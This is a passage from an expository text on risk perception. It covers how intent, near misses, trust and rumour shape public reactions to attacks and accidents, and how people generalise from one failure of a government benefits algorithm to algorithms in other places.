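Other experiments have isolated intent better. In 2013 the psychologists Ames and Fiske published a series of studies in which people judged identical harms caused either on purpose or by mistake. In one, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Intent to Harm*, a chief executive makes a bad investment and the employees lose part of their pay. Some participants read that he did it deliberately, so that the employees would work harder in future, and others read that he had made a mistake. Those who thought it was deliberate rated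 the pay cut as more damaging to the employees and their families, although the sum was the same.

Ames and Fiske found this effect in monetary estimates as well as ratings, and it persisted when they paid people to be accurate. Their analysis attributed all of it to the desire to blame someone. In Scientific American's *A "Blame Bias" Distorts Our Judgment*, Ames suggests that governments that overestimate the damage from terrorism may have fewer resources left for other harms, such as global warming.

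A government could reply that terrorists may strike again. That may be a good reason to spend more on counterterrorism, but it concerns future attacks and doesn't increase the damage already done. The same distinction complicates the theme-park results. The students may have rated terrorism as riskier because they expected more attacks, which would be signal value, or because deliberate harm seemed worse to them.

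Researchers could separate the two explanations by telling half the participants that the attacker had acted alone and was dead. This news should reduce concern sharply if people are worried about the attacker's next move, but much less if they mainly want to condemn the attack.

People want to punish those who do harm deliberately. In an experiment reported in *When empathy leads to aggression*, the average score for how severely people wanted to punish someone was 54.5 for deliberately hurting a person and 21.4 for doing so by accident. Even deliberately damaging an object scored higher than accidentally hurting a person, at 37.1. But people may want someone punished without expecting them to do it again.

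If perceived threat depends on what people know about the attacker, explaining the attacker's motives might also change it. An earlier experiment suggested that understanding terrorists' motives makes the terrorists seem less threatening. Leder repeated it with 188 people and found no convincing evidence of this. The replication also cast doubt on whether the original questions measured perceived threat properly, so the idea remains largely untested.

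### Six months after an attack

The students answered the survey only once, so it could not show how concern develops. *The Diffusion of Fear* (Burns and Slovic, 2008) uses a computer model of a city of one million adults to study this. In each scenario, an anthrax attack, a bomb or an accidental propane explosion hits a theme park near the city, endangering 1,000 people and killing 500 of them. The model follows the city's reaction for six months.

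Residents move between three groups: those at their usual level of concern, the concerned, and the fearful. The authorities' investigation gives television more to report, and the coverage makes people more aware of the event and more inclined to see it as dangerous. Worried people talk to about ten others a day at the height of the crisis, and some of those others become worried too. Public fear then slightly increases both the investigation and the coverage. Decision Research's *Estimating the Impact of a Terrorist Attack on an Urban Area* adds avoidance to this feedback loop, since people who stay away from an area give the media something new to cover.

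Other processes slow the reaction. People run out of acquaintances who haven't heard the news, and television moves on to other stories. Social services, religious groups and government agencies also step in to reassure people.

The speed at which the investigation builds up depends on this weighted sum:

(0.10 × casualty impact) + (0.85 × risk signal) + (0.05 × fear impact)

The model also allows for the available resources and any delay. "Risk signal" is a score from 0 to 1 for features of an event that portend immediate or future danger, which is close to what signal value means. The three events received different scores, and Burns and Slovic also gave them investigations of different lengths:

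| | Anthrax attack | Bomb | Propane explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk signal | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Length of investigation | 60 days | 30 days | 10 days |
| Residents fearful after two months | 44% | 24% | 20% |

Within days of the anthrax attack, more than 85 percent of the city is fearful. Fear peaks at about the same level after the bomb but subsides faster, largely because the investigation is shorter. The propane explosion causes a much smaller reaction overall, but after two months the levels of fear following the bomb and the propane explosion differ by only four percentage points.

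The researchers assumed from the start that attacks have higher signal value than accidents, so the model shows what might follow from that assumption, not whether it is true. They also assumed that casualties carry little weight, so the model cannot confirm the finding that casualties matter little.

Burns and Slovic based the model's risk signals on their survey and on conversations with emergency workers, and they used the survey to estimate how much people would talk to one another. They chose the lengths of the investigations themselves and relied on their own judgment for many of the curves that link one quantity to another, such as the one for how intense an investigation seems to the public. In the model, people become alarmed quickly and calm down slowly, which is plausible but partly an assumption.

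The researchers also set the minimum level of fear. Community groups try to reduce the number of fearful residents to 100,000, or 10 percent of the city, because the researchers thought a lower target might be unrealistic. If we count only the fear above that target, the figures after two months are 34 points for anthrax, 14 for the bomb and 10 for propane.

The speed of the community's response matters at least as much as the kind of event. The results in the table assume an average delay of three days before reassurance takes effect. With a one-day delay, only 20 percent of residents are still fearful two months after the anthrax attack, the same as for the propane explosion. With a five-day delay, 62 percent are still fearful.

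As a check, Burns and Slovic compared the 44 percent with a national survey taken two months after September 11, in which 21 percent of people said they were very afraid and 23 percent somewhat afraid. The totals match, but they warn that the two studies may not measure fear in the same way. The events were also very different, and a match on one number is weak evidence for a model with this many adjustable parts.

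### Do attacks always signal more than accidents?

Several kinds of event make it doubtful that an attack will always alarm people more than an accident with the same death toll, though the theme-park results can give that impression.

A negligent accident can also be a sign of more harm to come. The propane explosion causes a mild reaction in the simulation because the public is used to propane tanks and emergency crews know how to deal with them. Burns and Slovic add that there may be extensive outrage if negligence is involved, and negligence did influence the students' answers. Suppose the tank exploded because the park's owner had ignored failed inspections at all 40 of its parks. Visitors to the other 39 would then have good reason to expect another explosion. The path models of perceived managerial incompetence suggested that people react strongly to signs that managers cannot control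 a risk, even when no one intends harm.

Slovic and Weber's examples of events with extreme indirect effects include the Bhopal disaster, the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, and the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, as well as the Tylenol poisonings and September 11. They chose these events for their fame, so the list cannot show how often accidents have such effects, but it does show that an event can have them without a hostile actor.

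An attack by one person whom the police catch the same day may be a much weaker sign of future attacks than an attack by a group that escapes. In the table of attackers and tools, the arrest reduces the forecast from 2.3 attacks to 0.3. The remaining risk comes from imitators and the tool itself. The reduction depends on people believing that the attacker had no accomplices, which they may doubt if they distrust the police. A suicide attacker cannot strike again either. But suicide attacks also show that the threat of punishment will not deter everyone, which may be why suicide could matter to the students.

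Even attacks that kill many people sometimes change opinions very little. For *The Dynamics of Risk Perception for Soft Target Terrorism* (2018), Baucum, John and colleagues surveyed 496 Americans six times between June and November 2016. Several attacks happened during a survey round, so they could compare people who answered before an attack with those who answered after it.

After a gunman killed 49 people at a nightclub in Orlando, Florida, participants judged another attack more likely (by 0.44 standard deviations) and the overall risk higher (by 0.39). They didn't report feeling more afraid or taking more precautions, such as avoiding crowds. Neither a truck attack that killed 86 people in Nice, France, nor the shooting of three police officers in Baton Rouge, Louisiana, changed any of these measures.

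The result for Nice counts against the suggestion that people see any attack, wherever it happens, as a sign of disaster everywhere. Americans may have thought that an attack in France revealed little about the United States, or they may already have raised their forecasts after the Orlando attack a month earlier. The test for Baton Rouge was weaker because that survey round closed a day after the shooting, so few people can have answered in between. People who answer a survey early may also differ from those who answer late.

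The hardest comparison involves an event whose cause is unknown for weeks. Suppose people think there is a 30 percent chance that an explosion was an attack, in which case they expect 2.3 more attacks this year, and a 70 percent chance that it was an accident, in which case they expect 0.2 more accidents. Their overall forecast is

(0.30 × 2.3) + (0.70 × 0.2) = 0.83

more events. That is higher than the forecast of 0.3 for an attack whose perpetrator is in custody. An unexplained event can therefore be more ominous than a known attack, and it gives the authorities less idea of what to do about it.

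In practice, people may not keep in mind that an event could be either an accident or an attack. When a fertiliser depot exploded in West, Texas, two days after the Boston Marathon bombing in 2013, early reports treated the explosion as deliberate. In Toronto five years later, early reports treated a deliberate attack on pedestrians as a road accident. *Perceptions of Intentionality for Goal-Related Action* describes a dispute among psychologists about how people judge intent. Some think that people assume by default that actions are deliberate, even in obvious accidents, while others find that people weigh the context and possible motives with some care.

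Prejudice can also affect how people judge harm when the intent behind it is unclear. Staples and Plaks (2024), in *Observers’ motivated sensitivity to stigmatized actors’ intent*, gave 1,451 people descriptions of a killing and varied the killer's intentions and racial or political group. When the intent was ambiguous, participants judged killers from stigmatised groups more harshly. So the suspected culprit's identity may influence whether people see an unexplained event as the work of an enemy.

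### Does intent make concern last longer?

Burns argues in Cato Unbound that alarm lasts much longer after terrorism than after other disasters, whatever their size, partly because nobody can sound the "all clear". After a flood the water goes down, but an attacker who has done nothing for a year may have given up or may be preparing something worse.

A survey that finds more fear two months after an attack than after an accident does not show that intent slows recovery, because the attack may have frightened more people to begin with. Suppose 80 percent of a city is fearful after an attack and 40 percent after an accident, and both shares halve every 60 days. The share falls to 20 percent 120 days after the attack but only 60 days after the accident, even though the rate of decline is the same. To find out whether intent slows recovery, researchers need to measure that rate.

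Burns (2009), in *Public Response*, collected some estimates of the half-life of public reactions, meaning the time a reaction takes to fall by half:

| Event | Reaction | Half-life |
|---|---|---|
| London bombings, 2005 | Loss of train passengers | 45 days |
| September 11 attacks, 2001 | Loss of domestic air travel in the US | About 90 days |
| Collapse of Lehman Brothers, 2008 | Investors' fear, measured by an index of expected stock-market swings | 65 days |
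| Simulated anthrax attack | Community response in the model | 60 days |

The reaction to an investment bank's collapse, which was not an attack, had a half-life between those of the reactions to the two real attacks. The table includes no comparable accident, and it measures different kinds of reaction. The London figure also includes people whose trains were not running, because full service took time to restore, and further attempted bombings may have kept some passengers away. These estimates are not evidence that intent by itself makes concern fade more slowly, but they are too few and too mixed to rule it out.

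The simulation suggests a different explanation. The anthrax attack and the bomb are both deliberate and produce similar peaks in fear, but fear lasts longer after the anthrax attack, mainly because the investigation does. If so, an accident with no known cause could also worry people for a long time. None of the reported runs gives the propane explosion a 60-day investigation, which would test this. The 2001 anthrax letters killed five people, and it took an intensive investigation to establish that international terrorists were not responsible. Because the letters were both deliberate and long unsolved, we cannot tell from them which of the two kept people worried.

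The 2016 panel shows that a change in forecasts after an attack can be short-lived. On a scale from 2 to 8, participants' average estimate of the likelihood of another attack rose from 5.31 in June to 5.69 in July, then fell to 5.30 in August. The June average is not a true baseline because it includes answers from both before and after Orlando, but most of the July increase had disappeared by August.

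Other attitudes took longer to change. Burns cites a 2001 poll in which almost half of Americans strongly agreed that the government had to prevent terrorism, even at some cost to privacy and individual rights. Two years later the figure was still 30 percent. But accidents can have effects that last at least as long. Burns and Slovic's example of an attitude that resists change is the public's view of nuclear power after the Three Mile Island accident.

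## Why people read different messages in the same event

One night a tank at a chemical plant begins to overheat. A technician opens a cooling valve a few minutes before the tank would have burst. Nobody gets hurt, and the local newspaper reports the story. A supporter of the plant sees an accident that the staff prevented, while an opponent sees a plant that almost blew up. A newcomer to the town with no opinion of the plant isn't sure what to think.

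The story is invented, but disagreements like this are common. An event has signal value only through the people who interpret it, and they bring different beliefs to it, notice different parts of it and trust different people to explain it.

### How the same facts can push people apart

Different starting beliefs alone do not make people move in opposite directions. Suppose a well-run plant has a 2 percent chance of a dangerous fault each year, and its staff or equipment catch 95 percent of such faults in time. A badly run plant has a 10 percent chance of a fault and catches only half of them. The yearly chance of a near miss, meaning a fault caught in time, is therefore 1.9 percent at the well-run plant and 5 percent at the badly run one. By the Bayesian reasoning used earlier, a near miss multiplies each person's odds that the plant is badly run by 5/1.9, or about 2.6, whatever odds they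 started with.

But people may count only part of the evidence. The supporter may think that every plant has faults, so only the catch is evidence about how this one is managed. A catch is more likely at a well-run plant, so the odds of bad management fall by almost half (0.50/0.95). The opponent may think the technician just happened to walk past, which could have occurred at any plant, so only the fault counts and the odds rise fivefold (0.10/0.02).

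| Probability that the plant is badly run | Before | After, counting both | After, counting only the catch | After, counting only the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporter | 5% | 12% | 3% | 21% |
| Newcomer | 30% | 53% | 18% | 68% |
| Opponent | 80% | 91% | 68% | 95% |

If everyone counts both parts, everyone becomes more worried, and the gap between supporter and opponent hardly changes. If each counts only the part that fits their existing view, the supporter drops to 3 percent and the opponent rises to 95 percent. The newcomer could end up almost anywhere in between, depending on whose account of the night they find more convincing.

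### Supporters and opponents

Plous (1991) found this kind of selective attention in *Biases in the Assimilation of Technological Breakdowns*. He gave supporters and opponents of a technology identical accounts of a breakdown that did not end in catastrophe. Supporters focused on the safeguards having worked, while opponents focused on the breakdown having happened at all. Both sides' views became more extreme. This could happen without either side getting a fact wrong, so correcting factual errors would not have brought their views closer together.

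After a real catastrophe, supporters of a technology can't say that the safeguards worked. Opposition to nuclear power rose and stayed higher in Germany and Switzerland after the Fukushima accident of March 2011, but in Britain support dipped only moderately and soon recovered. *Reconciling nuclear risk* (Jones, Elgueta and Eiser, 2015) examined how British supporters kept their views.

About a month after the accident, 140 staff and students at the University of Sheffield designed an electricity supply for the country. They could choose coal, gas, nuclear power, renewables and imports, but no source could provide more than half the total. They therefore had to consider what would replace any source they rejected. On average they chose about as much nuclear power as a separate sample had chosen a year before the accident, between 21 and 24 percent in both cases. The 72 people who supported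 nuclear power gave it 36.5 percent of the supply on average, and the others gave it about 10 percent.

Jones and colleagues compare these reactions with four ways of coping with awkward news, which the psychologist Robert Abelson described in 1959. Eiser and others had already used them to explain why British opinion changed so little after Chernobyl. The ways differ in what they do to a person's forecast:

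| Way of coping | What a supporter might say | Likely effect on the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Denial | "That was a freak event." | Keeps it low everywhere |
| Differentiation | "Britain doesn't get tsunamis like that." | Keeps it low in Britain |
| Bolstering | "We still need the electricity." | None |
| Transcendence | "The industry will be safer because of this." | May lower it |

The Sheffield results point mainly to bolstering. Supporters thought nuclear power was safer and another disaster less likely, but these beliefs no longer predicted how much nuclear power people chose once the researchers controlled for whether they supported it at all. The remaining predictors were the belief that Britain needed nuclear power, the belief that it made the energy supply more secure, and a high opinion of one's own knowledge of electricity generation.

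A supporter who relies on bolstering can accept that an accident is ominous and still want the reactors. On average, the Sheffield supporters agreed slightly that Fukushima had led them to include less nuclear power. Steady support in polls therefore doesn't prove that an accident had low signal value, because support depends on the benefits people see as well as the harm they expect.

The survey can't show that supporters were defending themselves against bad news, since they may have believed for years that nuclear power was necessary. It also compared university volunteers with an earlier, nationally representative sample, although the two groups were similar in age and in their attitudes to the energy sources.

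### "It worked" or "it almost happened"

In *Close encounters*, the risk researcher Robin Dillon defines a near miss as an event in which a person has good reason to expect a disaster but escapes by chance. By that definition, the supporter and the opponent disagree about whether the overheating tank was a near miss. It was one if the technician just happened to come back for her coat, but not if a reliable alarm summoned her, because then the safeguards worked.

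People often fail to allow for luck. PsyPost describes an experiment in which participants judged pilots who had all taken off into the same conditions. Participants thought the pilots who crashed had made worse decisions and taken more risk than those whose flights were uneventful. They rated pilots who had a close call very similarly to those with uneventful flights.

Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argue in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* that organisations find it harder to learn from near misses than from obvious failures. In one experiment, people decided how to operate a simulated Mars rover whose wheels might fail. Everyone saw the same data on failures, but only one group also read a paragraph about an earlier near miss. That group took more risk, even though the earlier escape was due to luck and the wheels were no stronger.

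How people respond to a near miss depends on how they interpret it. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, studied decisions about evacuating a house before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the next danger and took more risk, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions. The pattern held among people with very different levels of expertise.

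Dillon distinguishes "resilient" near misses from "vulnerable" ones. A report that a hurricane passed and left a street undamaged encourages people to see a resilient near miss. If the report adds that a tree crushed a car whose driver had just gone indoors, it encourages them to see a vulnerable one. Dillon thinks such details change how much harm people imagine, but not how likely they think the event is. If so, a survey that measures only how likely people think another storm is will miss part of the hurricane's signal value.

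*Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015) describes a later hurricane experiment that included people who heard nothing about past storms. People who heard about a harmless near miss were less likely to protect themselves than either those who heard nothing or those who heard about a near miss with obvious bad consequences. The harmless near miss made people more optimistic in general but did not change their appetite for risk.

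Tinsley and colleagues consider this extra confidence illegitimate. That is fair if people already know the odds, as the rover's operators did, and luck alone explains the escape. *Construal level theory and risky decision making following near-miss events* (Kirshner, 2021) likewise attributes risky decisions after near misses to people focusing on the details of one case and neglecting base rates, which are how often something generally happens. Outside a laboratory, though, people rarely have reliable odds. A family that doesn't know whether its roof can withstand a hurricane learns something when the roof survives one. The supporter of the chemical plant is right to count the catch in the plant's favour, and is wrong only to ignore the fault.

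People can also feel relieved and become more cautious after the same event. *Risk perceptions and mitigation behaviors of residents following a near-miss wildfire* reports that residents thought the risk was lower after the fire than before it, yet were more likely to say they would take each of nine precautions. They may have felt safer because they planned to prepare, or because the fire had burned some of the fuel. A researcher who looked only at the planned precautions would have concluded that the fire had alarmed them.

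Outsiders learn of a near miss only if someone inside the organisation recognises it as one. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014) describes research by Peter Madsen on two decades of problems during unmanned NASA flights. NASA was less likely to report near misses when its safety climate was poor, and more likely when its leaders emphasised safety over other goals. A year with few reported near misses may therefore be a sign of a poor safety climate.

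### Whom people believe

The newcomer may ask someone else whether the technician was lucky, but the answer will matter only if the newcomer trusts that person. In *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy*, Slovic (1993) argued that trust is much easier to lose than to gain. He asked 103 students how 45 imaginary news items about a nuclear plant would affect their trust in its managers. Bad news had a much larger effect than good news. The only good news that made much difference was the creation of a board of local citizens and environmentalists with legal power to close the plant.

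Some of this asymmetry may be sound reasoning, since a failure can justify a much larger change in a forecast than a quiet year does. The good-news and bad-news items also differed in importance. Learning that managers hid a problem would reveal more than learning that they held an open day, so we can't tell from the ratings whether people would give more weight to bad news than to equally informative good news.

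In *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004) repeated the test with genetically modified food in Britain, where opinion was more divided. Bad news again had more effect overall. But people with firm views tended to interpret events in line with those views, while the undecided found bad news more informative. On that evidence, the newcomer is more likely than the supporter to lose trust in the plant after reading about the tank.

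Trust may separate supporters and opponents of nuclear power more than knowledge does. Levi and Holder (1988), in *Psychological Factors in the Nuclear Power Controversy*, surveyed 289 students at a university near a nuclear plant. Supporters knew as many facts about nuclear power as opponents did, but they had more trust in information from government and industry and in officials' willingness to protect the public. In Sheffield, by contrast, supporters and others had similar trust in the government. The Sheffield questions were about how openly the government would decide on new plants and their locations, so someone could trust engineers to run a reactor safely but doubt that ministers would consult the people living nearby.

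When people distrust the messenger, more information can make matters worse. Rogers (1997), in *The Dynamics of Risk Perception*, mentions an expensive, professional advertising campaign for a planned store of highly radioactive waste. It seemed to increase hostility to the project, and the sponsors ended the campaign early. Information can also alarm people who have little to fear when there is no obvious dispute. Rogers describes a study in which a short fact sheet about radon raised the perceived risk even in households with very little exposure.

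### Passing the story on

Many people in the town will hear about the tank from a neighbour who heard about it from someone else. Jagiello and Hills, discussed earlier, measured how information changes as it passes along a chain of people.

Researchers arranged 154 people in 14 chains. The first person in each chain read four balanced articles about either nuclear energy or food additives, then wrote a message for the second. The second person read only that message before writing to the third, and so on up to the eighth. After the fifth person, each chain split into two branches. The sixth person in one branch read the original articles as well as the latest message, while the sixth person in the other read only the message.

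On both topics, people added, dropped and distorted statements at average rates of between 35 and 46 percent each. Messages later in the chains were more negative than early ones, and negative statements made up 74 percent of the total for nuclear energy and 65 percent for food additives.

Rereading the articles made people more accurate but not much more balanced. After rereading, the sixth person distorted 20 percent of statements, compared with 61 percent in the other branch, and added more new statements. Yet the messages were not significantly less negative. A company may therefore fail to calm a rumour by publishing the full facts, because people may report those facts correctly but still select the alarming ones.

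The participants' own estimates of the risk also rose, by an average of 13 points on a 100-point scale. The rise was larger for people who had received a more negative message, especially if they knew little about the subject. People who received negative messages tended to write negative ones, and those who already knew more about the subject tended to write less negative ones.

It is less clear that dread drove the changes. The nuclear messages became significantly more negative along the chain and the messages about food additives did not, but a direct comparison found no significant difference between the two trends. With only seven chains for each topic, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. Nuclear energy and food additives also differ in many ways besides dread. The participants passed on arguments about a technology in general, so the results may not apply to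 news of a single event like the overheating tank.

### Calling a reaction amplified

A supporter of a chemical plant may complain that gossip has exaggerated a story about it, while an opponent may reply that the company is playing the story down. Busby and Duckett, who studied outbreaks of diseases that spread from animals to people, treat amplification as an accusation people make in exchanges like this.

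These accusations tend to be one-sided, because people see what others have left out more easily than what they have left out themselves. In the table about the tank, the supporter and the opponent both ignore half the evidence. The opponent's mistake happens to be smaller, since counting all the evidence would give 91 percent instead of 95 percent, while the supporter becomes less worried after an event that should have caused more worry. With different numbers the opponent could be further off, so people who accuse someone of amplification need to argue from the evidence, not from how upset that person sounds.

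### When similar events repeat

Suppose a dangerous fault happens at the plant in each of the next four years too, and somebody always catches it in time. The supporter started with a 5 percent chance that the plant was badly run. What the supporter believes at the end depends on how the events count:

| Near misses so far | Counting both the fault and the catch | Counting only the catch |
|---|---|---|
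| 1 | 12% | 3% |
| 3 | 49% | 0.8% |
| 5 | 87% | 0.2% |

A series of near misses can therefore convince one person that the plant is dangerous and another that near misses never lead to accidents. The second person has some reason to think so, since a plant that catches only half its faults would catch five in a row only about 3 percent of the time. But a well-run plant should have a dangerous fault only once in 50 years, on average, and this one has had five in five years. Perhaps the plant is good at catching faults but bad at preventing them, a possibility the example left out. Even if it catches 95 percent of them, one fault a year means an accident about every 20 years.

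Repeated events are most likely to confirm a pattern when people keep track of the faults and think they share a cause, such as poor maintenance. Habituation is more likely when people remember mainly that each scare ended well, and it can also set in when nothing new has happened. *Evolving Risk Perceptions About Near-Miss Terrorist Events* combines a field study with two laboratory experiments on attacks that failed. As time passed, people thought the failed attack had been less close to succeeding, which partly explained why they also thought similar attacks were less likely. People can come to see an attack that "almost happened" as one that "did not happen", although the facts are the same. Concern about terrorism in general faded more slowly than concern about that particular kind of attack.

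False alarms do not always make people ignore the next warning. In 1996 many people in South Carolina evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead. Hurricane Fran threatened the coast later that year. Dillon describes a study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter, who looked for a "cry wolf" effect and found that the unnecessary evacuation played only a minor part in people's decisions about Fran. One false alarm is a weak test of that effect, though, and people might react differently after several.

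People's past experiences also affect how they read an event. *The Effects of Past Hurricane Experiences on Evacuation Intentions through Risk Perception* (Demuth, Morss and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes six aspects of coastal residents' experience of hurricanes. A family that lost its roof in a hurricane and a family that spent a night in traffic on an unnecessary evacuation may have learned opposite lessons.

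Rogers notes that people near nuclear plants tend to rate the risk lower than people farther away. Familiarity may be one reason. Someone who has lived beside a plant for ten years and seen one fire has also seen about 3,650 days without one, while a person in another state may have heard of the plant four times, always because something went wrong. Other possible reasons are that neighbours depend on the plant for work and that the most worried residents have moved away.

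Rogers compared two Texas communities to see which kind of experience changes people's minds about risk. Odessa had a chemical plant fire in August 1992, and La Porte was in the middle of a long dispute over a proposed hazardous waste incinerator. He expected the dispute to change perceptions more than the fire, even though the incinerator hadn't been built, because a dispute reminds people of the danger at every meeting and in every news report, long after a fire would be over. He concluded that the social processes that keep a risk in public view matter at least as much as its physical and psychological characteristics.

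Rogers surveyed both communities by telephone in the spring of 1992, before the fire in Odessa, and interviewed many of the same people again a year later. This is better than asking people afterwards how an event changed their minds, because they may not remember what they used to think. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2017) surveyed more than 900 American adults for *Recollection Bias and Its Underpinnings*, and over 60 percent rated the current risk of a terrorist attack no higher than they recalled rating it before earlier attacks. Some may have expected such attacks all along, but others had probably forgotten how surprised they were.

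## How the public reads AI failures and AI misuse

People who live near a chemical plant can weigh a mishap there against years of safe operation. Most people have no such record for the AI system that calculates their benefits or steers the car in the next lane, so they have to judge its mistakes by other information, such as what they have heard about other AI systems.

### AI's place on the map of perceived risk

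In the 1984 studies, students saw an accident as a stronger warning when it involved a hazard that scored high on dread risk and unknown risk. To predict how people will see an AI accident, we would need AI's scores on the same two factors. Recent surveys provide only some of this information, because many asked about other things.

PsyPost's *A major new study charts the surprising ways people weigh AI's risks* describes a survey in which people rated AI scenarios on how likely they were, how risky they seemed to them personally, how useful they would be, and whether they were good or bad overall. *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education* (2026) measured how risky people found ten uses of AI, how willing they were to adopt them, and how concerned they were about twelve named risks. *The Influence of Different Types of Trust, Perceived Objectivity, and Perceived Risk* used the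 psychometric method itself, but concentrated on how subjective a task is and how risky an AI error would be.

Answers to these questions don't show where AI falls on the map of perceived risks. Someone might call an AI system very risky because nobody can control it, because it could kill many people at once, or because it could take their job. Only the first two reasons have much to do with dread risk.

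AI probably has no single position. Railways didn't in Kraus and Slovic's study, and AI covers a wider range of things. A system that recommends films has little in common with one that controls a power grid. *Why do people resist AI-based autonomous cars?* applies Slovic's approach to one use of AI, which seems more promising than asking about all its uses together.

We can still work out what the 1984 correlations would predict for a given position. If the two factors are uncorrelated, the best prediction is

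signal value = (0.58 × dread risk) + (0.71 × unknown risk)

with each quantity in standard deviations above or below the average hazard. The positions in this table are invented:

| Imagined use of AI | Dread risk | Unknown risk | Predicted signal value of an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends films | −1 | +1 | 0.13 |
| Screens job applications | 0 | +1 | 0.71 |
| Controls a power grid | +1 | +1 | 1.29 |
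| Controls a power grid, after people have got used to it | +1 | 0 | 0.58 |

The formula does not include the number of deaths, so even a failure that hurts no one should strike people as a serious warning if they dread the system and think nobody understands it. A score of 1.29 would put the power grid system above about 90 percent of hazards, assuming a normal distribution. Based on the last row, the effect could shrink by more than half as the technology becomes familiar.

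This is only a prediction from students' ratings of 30 older hazards, which did not include AI. The formula also leaves out how well people handle the accident, which seemed to matter a great deal at Three Mile Island and Ginna.

Most people may not think of AI mainly as a possible catastrophe. DIZH, a digitalisation programme run by universities in Zurich, summarises three online experiments by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants worried more about immediate problems such as job loss and discrimination than about AI threatening humanity, and their concern about the immediate problems stayed high even after they had read dramatic warnings. Losing a job to a machine may be frightening, but it doesn't involve the sudden mass death that contributed so much to the dread of nuclear power.

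These experiments measured general concern, and the warnings were arguments, not events. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) gives an overview of the many polls on AI, but a poll that finds widespread worry can't show that any particular failure caused it. Some people may worry about technology in general, and might have been just as worried if the failure had never happened. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) starts from the observation that people who feel threatened by one kind of technology tend to feel threatened by others. It groups American adults by how they see AI's risks and benefits, and relates the groups to attitudes about driving safety.

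### From one algorithm to another

In 2016 Arkansas began using an algorithm to decide how much home care disabled residents should receive. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, had been getting 56 hours a week. The algorithm cut that to 32 without explanation.

*Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) used her story in an experiment. Half the participants read that an algorithm had made the decision, and half that a person had. Everyone then rated another algorithm, or another person, doing the same job in Kentucky on a scale from 1 ("Unlikely to make wrong calculations") to 7 ("Likely to make wrong calculations").

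The researchers ran 13 studies of this kind, with 3,724 participants in total. In each of the four below, people expected more trouble from another algorithm than from another person:

| Failure that participants read about | Participants | Another algorithm will fail | Another person will fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut in home care in Arkansas | 205 recruited online | 5.32 | 4.84 |
| Wrong benefit payments in Britain | 300 matched to the US population | 4.81 | 4.30 |
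| False accusations of fraud in Michigan | 202 with a background in technology | 5.30 | 4.78 |
| Wrong unemployment benefits in Michigan | 502 recruited online | 5.44 | 4.77 |

Longoni and colleagues call this algorithmic transference. The effect is real but modest. In the first three studies the difference was about 0.35 standard deviations, so if we picked one person from each group at random, the one who had read about an algorithm would give the higher rating about 60 percent of the time.

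But none of these comparisons includes people who read about no failure, so we don't know what participants would have expected without reading about one. Suppose they would have rated algorithms 5.0 and human officials 4.2. The Arkansas story would then have raised the rating by about 0.3 for algorithms and 0.6 for human officials. The human official's failure would have been the stronger signal, even though the algorithm ended up with the worse rating.

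In the last study in the table, the researchers tried to account for prior expectations by having everyone first read that between 35 and 40 percent of unemployment benefit calculations are wrong. But this single figure covered all calculations, so participants could still assume that algorithms made more than their share of the errors.

A later study provides better evidence. Some participants read that states use different contractors and that their algorithms therefore have very little in common. This lowered the rating for the second algorithm from 5.28 to 4.64, close to the 4.45 for a person. If people had simply thought that algorithms were bad at the job, this information should have had much less effect.

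### How much should people generalise?

Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a state's benefits algorithm is unreliable. An unreliable algorithm has a 60 percent chance of causing a scandal in its first few years, and a reliable one has a 10 percent chance. After a scandal in Arkansas, Bayes' rule puts the chance that the Arkansas algorithm is unreliable at

(0.20 × 0.60) / [(0.20 × 0.60) + (0.80 × 0.10)] = 60%

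What this means for Kentucky depends on the chance, *s*, that the two states are in effect using the same system. If they are, the estimate for Kentucky should also be 60 percent. If the systems have nothing to do with each other, it should stay at 20 percent. So the estimate for Kentucky is (*s* × 60%) + ((1 − *s*) × 20%):

| Chance that the systems are in effect the same | Chance that Kentucky's algorithm is unreliable |
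|---|---|
| 0% | 20% |
| 25% | 30% |
| 50% | 40% |
| 100% | 60% |

Longoni and colleagues think people behave as if *s* were higher for algorithms than for human officials. Participants rated algorithms as more similar to one another than people are (5.60 against 4.46 on a seven-point scale), and this statistically accounted for most of the difference in their forecasts. Participants who scored high on a 16-question test of AI knowledge generalised about as much as those who scored low.

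The paper's subtitle calls this overgeneralising. Longoni and colleagues point out that agencies build their own systems or buy them from various contractors, so the systems are unlikely to be much alike. But the experiments only compared reactions to algorithms with reactions to people. They did not test whether either reaction was correct, which would require knowing how often the systems really fail together. If two agencies buy different products that rely on the same underlying model, a fault in one may well be present in the other, and someone who treats them as unrelated will underestimate that risk.

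How a report describes a failure may also affect how far the damage spreads. In another of the studies, 299 people read about the same mistake, attributed to an algorithm, a person or a brand. On average, they rated the likelihood that another of the same kind would fail at 5.14 for algorithms, 4.46 for people and 4.21 for brands. A company that blames "the algorithm" for an error may therefore protect its staff but harm everyone else who uses algorithms.

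The failures also made people less inclined to claim benefits. Parents and expectant parents who had read about an algorithm's mistakes with family benefits rated their reluctance to apply at 3.97 out of 7, compared with 2.93 for those who had read about a person's mistakes. These were stated intentions, and someone who urgently needs the money may apply anyway. But if some families were deterred from applying, a failure in one state could leave people in another state poorer.

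The difference disappeared when participants learned that the second algorithm would only assist a human official, who would make the final decision. They rated the chance of an error at 4.30, against 5.39 for an algorithm deciding alone. An official who checks the algorithm's work might catch its mistakes, so it would be sensible to expect fewer errors even from an algorithm identical to the one that failed. The lower rating therefore may not mean that participants generalised less.

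### Other explanations

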